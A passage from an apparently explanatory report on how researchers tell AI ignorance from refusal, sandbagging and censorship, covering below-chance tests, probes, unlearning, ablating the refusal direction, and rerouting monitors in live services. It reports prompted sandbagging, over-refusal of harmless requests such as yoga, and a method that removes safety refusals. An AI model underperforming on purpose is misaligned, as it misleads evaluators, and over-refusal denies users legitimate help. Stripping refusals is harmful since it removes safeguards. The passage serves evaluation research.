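Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model gets right. Only about one guesser in 1,000 would do this badly. Someone who gave 100 such tests to guessing models would still have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one score this low.

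A score of 12 can have causes other than sandbagging. A model that always chooses A will get exactly 12 right if A is the correct answer 12 times. If many questions include a tempting wrong option, as ACE2 might be for poliovirus, a model with a little knowledge can do worse than one with none. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which applies the same calculation to hearing tests, also lists technical and procedural errors as possible causes. In a test of a language model, one such error could be an answer key shifted by one line.

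A score near chance doesn't rule out faking, either. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which the test caught 40% to 60% of people who were faking and cleared about 95% of those who weren't. Nearly half of the fakers had deliberately mixed right and wrong answers.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the method on three small language models that were told to underperform. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, so none was below chance.

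When told to do badly, Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave their usual answer to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama did get worse, but apparently because it favored two options rather than because it avoided correct answers. It chose E for 32% of the questions and F for 26%, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised its score by 33 points.

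When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. Both could avoid correct answers, so inability alone doesn't explain why they didn't score below chance when given a general instruction to underperform. Llama stayed above 10% even with the more specific instruction.

Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the original order of the test's options. Cacioli checked this by rotating the options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly.

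The preference is clear across the whole test but not for individual questions. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed preference. The other two models again largely ignored the instruction. A sudden clustering of answers on a few letters may be a useful warning sign, but so far it has been seen in only one small model. Nobody knows how often other unusual prompts produce it.

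### Revealing a skill or teaching it

In the auditing games, fine-tuning on a single game of tic-tac-toe taught models the answer rather than eliciting it. Most of the models, including honest ones, then won or drew almost every time, which looked like a great success for elicitation. But their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the game it had just seen.

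When a model gives the missing answer only after training, the training may have revealed a skill it already had, which means it could have answered all along. But if the training taught the skill, the original failure was real inability, and the model's improvement is no evidence against that. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden skill and an absent one can produce identical scores before training, and that scores can rise afterwards in both cases.

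A large improvement doesn't show that the model learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* explains this for a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

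Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts and the same wrong answer the other 999 times. If the reward for the correct answer is higher by 5β, that answer's share rises to about 13%. If it is higher by 10β, the share is about 96%. The model then looks very different, but training has only made an answer it already gave more frequent. Researchers can check for this by sampling the model thousands of times before they train it.

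The amount of training data is another clue. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so when Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a coding model's ability with one, it must have been there before. Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs from training:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓᵢ − L over the training examples. Here ℓᵢ measures, in bits, how poorly the model predicted the answer to example i just before training on it, and L is the trained model's average on the same measure for new questions. In an invented example, two models answer questions with four equally likely answers, so a guess scores 2 bits, and both models end up at 0.1. If one model guesses on 10 examples and then performs at its final level, it has absorbed 10 × 1.9 = 19 bits. If the other guesses on 5,000 examples first, it has absorbed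 9,500. The much smaller total suggests that the first model already had the skill, whereas the second had to learn it.

A low figure is not proof, though. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can convey a lot when the rule is simple, as in the tic-tac-toe game. Models also improve quickly at first because they learn the expected answer format, which has little to do with the skill itself.

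A stronger control is to retrain the model only on facts that don't reveal the answers being tested. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied methods meant to erase certain facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one experiment, the facts were the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of these facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining could uncover the remaining facts but not teach them.

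For every erasure method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining restored at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts left out of the retraining. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information without removing it. Because the questions were multiple-choice, lucky guesses raised accuracy both before erasure and after retraining, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than 88%.

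This design depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from one of their datasets and made another from random names and birth years, which cannot be inferred from each other. They also explain why the speed of relearning is hard to interpret by itself. If a model recovers its accuracy after 100 training steps, judging whether that is fast requires knowing how long a model that never had the information would take.

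Training on one set of facts can bring back another. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in networks trained on logical clauses, where the researchers could follow individual neurons. After they erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses brought it back. The network's parameters consistently moved along the same line as during the erasure, rather than at random, which suggests that the training was partly undoing the erasure. The network had stored the clauses in partly shared features, so training on some of them restored others. Something similar may have happened when honesty training uncovered facts about Falun Gong, but nobody has tested that.

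The missing baseline can come from a comparison model that never had the knowledge, such as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained without texts on biological threats. Even prompts designed to defeat safeguards drew little from these models, and they stayed close to chance on questions without answer options. If a technique raises a model's score but not the comparison model's, it is probably revealing knowledge. If both scores rise, the technique is supplying some of the answers or improving the model's guesses.

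Such comparison models are expensive because someone has to repeat the pretraining, and nobody outside the company can build an exact one for a closed commercial model. With an open-weight model, a researcher could come close to settling the student's question by fine-tuning it on the receptors of other viruses, such as CD4 for HIV, and then asking about poliovirus. They would give the same training to a similar model that had never seen any virology. If only the first model then named CD155, it must have had the answer before the fine-tuning.

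## Looking inside the model with probes and ablations

Researchers can fine-tune a model to find out what information it already contained. If the model is open-weight, they can also record what it computes while it processes the student's question, without changing its parameters. They can then search the record for the missing fact, or switch off one part of the computation and see whether the answer appears.

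### Training and testing a probe

A language model processes text in layers, often 30 or more. For each token, a layer passes the next layer a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or tone.

A linear probe reads off one such property. The usual kind computes

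p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The output p estimates the probability that the property is present. To train the probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers to questions. A program then adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

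For the student's question, the examples could be viruses paired with right and wrong receptors. If a probe trained without poliovirus scores "poliovirus, CD155" above "poliovirus, ACE2" and other candidates, the activations probably contain information about the right answer.

Researchers have to test a probe on examples it wasn't trained on, because it has enough weights to memorise its training set. With 4,000 activations per example, a linear probe can usually fit 4,000 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Researchers who train a probe for each layer and keep the best one need a third set of examples, separate from the training and test sets, to choose it, because the best score from 30 layers is partly luck.

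A probe can pass this test and still owe its accuracy to memorising. If it learns to label parts of speech, for instance, many words will appear in both the training and the test sentences. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

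selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control is less convincing than one that scores 94% and 70%. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than more complex probes of similar accuracy.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when it writes its answer. The probe may also have detected something that merely correlates with the property, as the probes on the censored Qwen3 models may have done.

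### Ignorance and failed recall

Models sometimes give wrong answers about facts that they can state correctly in other circumstances. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected six answers to each of many trivia questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If all six were wrong, they attributed the failure to ignorance. If all six were right, they assumed that the model knew the fact and asked again with a different prompt. They excluded questions that got a mix of right and wrong answers.

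The new prompts ranged from a request for factual answers to a series of examples with wrong answers. Depending on the prompt, the models got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. Even the request for factual answers led to some errors. For example, Gemma had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon when told to be factual.

Simhi and colleagues then added another instruction, to answer precisely "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those attributed to ignorance. They also trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. The classifier was right about 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations contain some information about the cause of an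 error, but not enough to diagnose an individual answer.

Six wrong answers are weak evidence of ignorance, though. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

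The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on the output, the model has "hidden knowledge".

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It occasionally generated "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of these two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. However, the probe gave its top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465.

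On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained and tested on different facts, so it could not simply have memorised the answers. Some of these top rankings may be luck, since a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first, particularly when there are few candidates.

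*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reached a similar conclusion without access to activations, so it could include closed models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. It counted the fact as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

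GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. The scoring widens the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The high encoding rates may not apply to subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly.

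*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller cue, only the first token of the answer. For comparison, it also uses the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and about equally probable.

No developer has an obvious reason to hide which band played at a Manchester club. Models evidently fail to produce many facts they have learned, even when no rule forbids the answer. Finding CD155 in a model's activations would rule out ignorance, but an investigator would still need evidence of what kept it out of the answer.

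### Signals of a familiar name

Models also have internal signals that affect whether they try to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a small number of recurring components called features. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact it was asked for wrong.

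Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made the model refuse almost every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

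In March 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and features for familiar people and subjects suppress this group. When a user asks which sport the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin" plays, the "can't answer" features stay active and Claude apologises. For Michael Jordan, they are weaker or inactive, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the features for known answers in the Batkin case, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic described declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour.

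A familiar name can switch off this default even if the model lacks the fact requested. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. Some of the features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. The same could happen with poliovirus, a familiar virus whose receptor few people have heard of. The student would then get "ACE2" because the model recognised the virus, with no filter or rule involved.

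Anthropic's account of the mechanism is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect.

### Removing the refusal direction

These interventions go further than a probe because they test causes. In ablation, a researcher removes part of the computation. If the output changes, that part contributed to it, at least under the conditions of the test.

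The best-known example is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and compared the models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

r = mean(h | harmful requests) − mean(h | harmless requests)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. After ablation, the share of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests that contained typical refusal phrases fell from 95% to 1%.

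Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B normally listed the health benefits of yoga when asked, but now refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added direction caused this refusal, so the stated reason was not the cause.

General ability barely changed after the ablation. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each of the five families. That test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

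Removing a direction is very unlikely to teach a model new facts, so any correct information that appears afterwards must have been available before. However, the study measured whether replies contained refusal phrases or harmful content, not whether that content was accurate, so a model that stops refusing may be making up its answers.

The researchers also asked the altered Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should reject. It chose the same three as the original model, including one for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, which it said it should reject because it was "a factual question, but it's not a request for a creative response". The ablation had removed the refusals but left the model's account of which requests it should refuse largely intact.

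It is unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues found that it also separated harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have not yet learned to refuse. It may therefore represent something like danger, which safety training then connects to refusal. That would help explain why refusal training can also make a model refuse a schoolbook question about poliovirus.

A failed ablation is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a model depends on the information that direction carries. Other directions may carry the same information, and a new probe trained after the ablation could reveal it.

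### Several kinds of refusal

If refusals from inability and refusals from policy had separate directions, an investigator might be able to tell them apart by ablating one direction at a time. Later studies give this idea some support, but the two kinds of refusal overlap.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 sets of requests, including ones that were harmful, lacked information, or were beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for inability or missing information.

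Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% remained for requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. Strengthening any of the 11 directions, however, made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison using 213 sets of four matched requests. In one type of set, each request asks for a phone number. One request names a fictional target, so nobody could answer it, and another names a real but sensitive target, so the model should decline. Each of these two is paired with a similar request that the model can answer.

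In six models, the directions for safety refusals and for refusals from lack of knowledge had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. A probe trained on safety refusals also recognised refusals from lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals from lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds differed most clearly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the grounds. They kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the pattern may be less clear in borderline cases.

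Recognising that a question has no answer is also different from refusing it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction for recognising impossible maths and coding problems was almost at right angles to the safety-refusal direction (0.087). The recognition direction was only partly aligned (0.40) with the direction for responding appropriately, which may help explain why models answer questions they internally recognise as impossible. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats declining an unanswerable question and refusing a harmful one as distinct but connected.

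Because the two kinds of refusal overlap, a probe that detects a refusal may not show which kind it is. Ablation can also remove a justified refusal. After Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction from the smaller Gemma model, the model refused far fewer questions about names it knew nothing about.

### Refusing questions about images

Instructions, training and internal activations can each produce the same refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) compared all three in models that interpret images. It used 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures, because the questions were vague, subjective, based on a false premise or dependent on missing context. The pictures and questions stayed the same throughout, so the available evidence did too.

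| Condition | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Instruction to refuse if the image lacks evidence | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Instruction to refuse unsafe requests | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Training on example answers | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Training on preferred answers (SimPO method) | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| Shifting activations towards refusal | 21.9% | 31.0% | 39.9% |

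The percentages are refusal rates, as judged by another AI model. The instructions in the table came before the question. Moving the instruction about missing evidence to after the question lowered the refusal rate by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised it by 15 points in Qwen. Across all the instructions, changing the position flipped 14% to 24% of individual responses from an answer to a refusal or the reverse.

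Training on example answers had the largest effect in the table, but up to 31% of the resulting responses mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer. A model that had detected the missing evidence should not give such mixed responses. Even the instruction about unsafe requests made the smallest model refuse about twice as often, although none of the questions was dangerous.

For the last row, the researchers calculated a direction from questions that each model had naturally answered or refused. Shifting activations along it raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than shifting them along a random direction or one calculated from shuffled labels. The models still described pictures on request, so they were not refusing everything. Suresh and colleagues caution that this result shows the direction can cause refusals, not that the unaltered models use it to decide whether a picture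 contains the answer.

### The poliovirus question on an open model

Suppose an open-weight model declines to answer the student's question. A researcher ablates the refusal direction and, separately, tests a probe trained on the receptors of other viruses.

| Response after ablation | Probe | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Names CD155 | Not needed | Suppression: the model had the answer, and its tendency to refuse held it back |
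| Still no correct answer | Ranks CD155 above the other candidates | Another obstacle, such as failed recall or a different kind of refusal |
| Still no correct answer | Finds no sign of CD155 | Ignorance is likelier, but not proved |

One question is too few to draw a firm conclusion from the probe. With ten candidate receptors, a useless probe would rank CD155 first one time in ten, so the researcher should also test it on other viruses held out of its training. If the result is negative, the probe may have had too few training examples or read the wrong layer, or the model may store the fact in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

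The first row is the clearest, but the ablation could give the same result whether the developer meant the model to refuse this question or the refusal was a side effect, because activations only show how a model arrives at a refusal.

Outsiders can't run either test on a closed model because they can't access its activations. Anthropic could trace the answer about Michael Batkin inside Claude because it owns the model. A student with a commercial chatbot could still use Calderon and colleagues' method by pasting in an encyclopedia passage about poliovirus that stops just before the receptor's name. If the chatbot continues with "CD155" but declines to name the receptor when asked directly, it doesn't lack the fact.

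## Observing live services: filters, rerouting and sudden changes

A student using a commercial chatbot can't inspect the model but can observe the product around it. Filters and rerouting act outside the model, so they often leave traces outside the text of an answer. If a product answered a question yesterday and declines it today, the earlier answer shows what the system can do.

### Error codes, stop reasons and model names

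When a developer sends a request through a company's programming interface, or API, the response usually includes, along with the text, the model's name and a stop reason, a short code for why the text ended. In OpenAI's interface, "stop" means the model finished by itself, "length" that it reached the output limit, and "content_filter" that a filter removed something. The limit is probably enough to explain a thin answer marked "length". A refusal marked "stop" is the model's own text, but the reason for it could be the model's training or its system prompt. App users rarely see these codes.

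Apps reveal some interventions by accident because they display text while the model is still generating it. A filter on the output may therefore remove an answer after the user has started reading it. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched answers about Chinese politics appear and then vanish, replaced by a suggestion to talk about something else. A lost connection can also cut off an answer, but it would not replace the text with a polite message. The deleted text shows that the model could generate an answer, but the answer may not have been accurate.

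A similar case became well known in late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. The names caused no error through OpenAI's API, so the cause had to be in the app, not the model. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. Users had correctly inferred that there was a filter, but their theories about why it blocked Mayer were wrong.

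Error codes can be ambiguous too. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English, with scoring rules that count error codes indicating filtering as a form of soft censorship. All the requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Either OpenRouter or the company serving the model can return an error, and the cause may be an overloaded server or a wrongly formatted request. An auditor can check for overload by sending a harmless question at the same moment, since an overloaded server would probably reject both.

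### Requests sent to another model

Rerouting is harder to notice than an error because the user still gets an answer. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, announced automated monitors for suspicious activity and warned that they might affect developers who do security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity.

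On 12 February, a user who had worked with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and posted the result on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, as *Ask HN* (2026). The log listed the responding model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This entry is good evidence of a switch, whereas slowness alone could have had many causes. The log did not show why the switch happened. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user suspected that the company was testing different models on its customers.

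The same thread quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that the company planned to notify users when it rerouted them. Some users must therefore have received the weaker model before the notices existed. *Cyber Safety* reports that a test version of the command-line tool already displayed them and that other versions would follow within days.

OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Affected users could report the mistake or regain access by verifying their identity. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This is unconfirmed. If it is true, those users lost access because a system that OpenAI had deliberately introduced malfunctioned.

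The checks also applied to whole accounts, although OpenAI planned to move most of them to individual requests. Account-level checks can make a comparison of matched prompts misleading. A developer with a flagged account might send one question about security and an equally hard one about something harmless, get the weaker model both times, and conclude that the subject made no difference.

OpenAI's current services give clearer signals. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a blocked API request returns the error code "cyber_policy", which can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. After repeated flags, OpenAI can suspend access for one user, or for a whole organisation if it doesn't give its users separate identifiers. An OpenAI help page lists the messages users may see, including one that explains that the request needs additional safety checks and offers the option to switch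 to a faster model that may be less capable.

A code that names a policy is much better evidence than "I can't help with that". But the provider writes the codes and fills in the model name, and a dishonest provider could enter any name it liked.

### The same model without the company's service

Outsiders rely less on the provider's claims when a model is open-weight. They can run the published model on their own computers, without the provider's filters or hidden instructions, and compare its answers with those of the provider's app. A restriction that remains when they run the model themselves must come from the model itself.

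Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (*R1dacted*, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1 in this way. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o about subjects that China censors, and removed any that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, meaning it skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or recited the official Chinese position. Only 2.7% of these responses were refusals.

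Those questions can't show how often R1 censors in general, because the team selected them for having been censored. A second set, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, is more useful for that. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

A data gap is unlikely to explain these results. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, yet V3 gave censored responses to only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. The way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates this contrast, but probably doesn't account for all of it. R1 also summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship. A simple block on sensitive words would have prevented this. R1's post-training is therefore the most likely cause.

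This might take little post-training. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other Chinese political subjects and more often skipped its reasoning on science questions, although none of the 30 examples concerned either.

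QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the team ran it locally. It was significantly stricter in Alibaba's official web chat, though the paper gives no count. Most of QwQ's refusals therefore seem to come from the service, while R1's censorship is in the model. The figure of 13 may understate how restricted the local QwQ is, because it covers only clear refusals and the team had chosen the questions for their effect on R1.

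A difference between the app and the local model doesn't prove that the app has a filter. The company may run the app with a system prompt, different settings or a newer version of the model. The opposite result can mislead as well. If the app names CD155 as the poliovirus receptor and the local model doesn't, the app may have found the answer with a search engine.

### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

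Researchers can't run a closed model locally for comparison, but they can compare versions of the service from different dates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered through its API. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 numbers. Many users took this as confirmation of their existing belief that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied.

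All 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and argued that the test could not distinguish a lost ability from a changed habit of answering. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability q. If a share s of the test numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

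When every number is prime, s is 1 and the accuracy is q, so the test measures only how often this model answers "prime". When half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% whatever q is.

| Test numbers | Model that always answers "prime" | Model that always answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 50% | 50% |

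A switch from habitually answering "prime" to habitually answering "composite" would therefore look like a collapse on the original test, although neither model can recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found roughly this pattern. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

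Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so the objection was right about that version. But the March version could not have scored 84% on a balanced test just by guessing. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right.

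The two teams' results differ because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes, neither below 30, so there were no shortcuts. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could spot many easy cases, such as even numbers, but it also made simple mistakes, such as writing that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. It seems to have had a modest ability that worked only on easy numbers.

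A comparison of prompts shows more clearly what had happened to that ability by June. Chen and colleagues asked some questions with an instruction to think step by step and some without. They did the same for a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
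|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Prime or composite, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the two versions performed similarly, and the June version was slightly better at happy numbers. The large gaps appear only with the instruction, which the June version mostly did not follow. Its average reply to the prime question was 3.9 characters long, compared with 638 in March, so GPT-4 had evidently stopped writing out its working when given this prompt. That is a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have restored the old accuracy.

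The coding test had a similar weakness. The June version added text around its code, and the original test ran the output exactly as written, so correct code could be counted as a failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the difference between lost ability and changed behaviour was little comfort to a business whose software relied on the old prompts. They also reported that Zaharia had confirmed that the paper did not accuse OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose. Before-and-after scores can't show whether OpenAI wanted shorter answers or got them as a side effect of other training.

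### America.gov and the 2020 election

Chen and colleagues could return to both versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept them available. Most products don't keep old versions available, so outsiders have to reconstruct a change from whatever people happened to ask at the time.

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find government information and services. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how the chatbot responded when asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. On the day of the launch, it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The next day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or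 analysis of past elections."

The change was narrow, and on 30 September the chatbot still contradicted Donald Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, citing official statistics. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". AFP wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

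The change may not have happened overnight. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the refusals began on launch day, while Trump was still speaking at the event. The chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Fortune's headline for the article said that "the White House made the chatbot stop answering", but the article offers no evidence of who made the change.

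Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the refusals also varied. At about 9:15 a.m. on 30 September, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won the election. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the correct answer. In Florida, the response sometimes depended on how the question was worded. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from launch day, including that Biden had won.

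The system had already produced the information in earlier answers, which rules out inability and a data gap. A general outage or a switch to a much weaker model would probably have affected the inflation question too. The refusals also cited a rule about the chatbot's scope. Together, these facts make some restriction on political questions very likely, but they don't show when someone introduced it or whether anyone meant it to cover the 2020 election.

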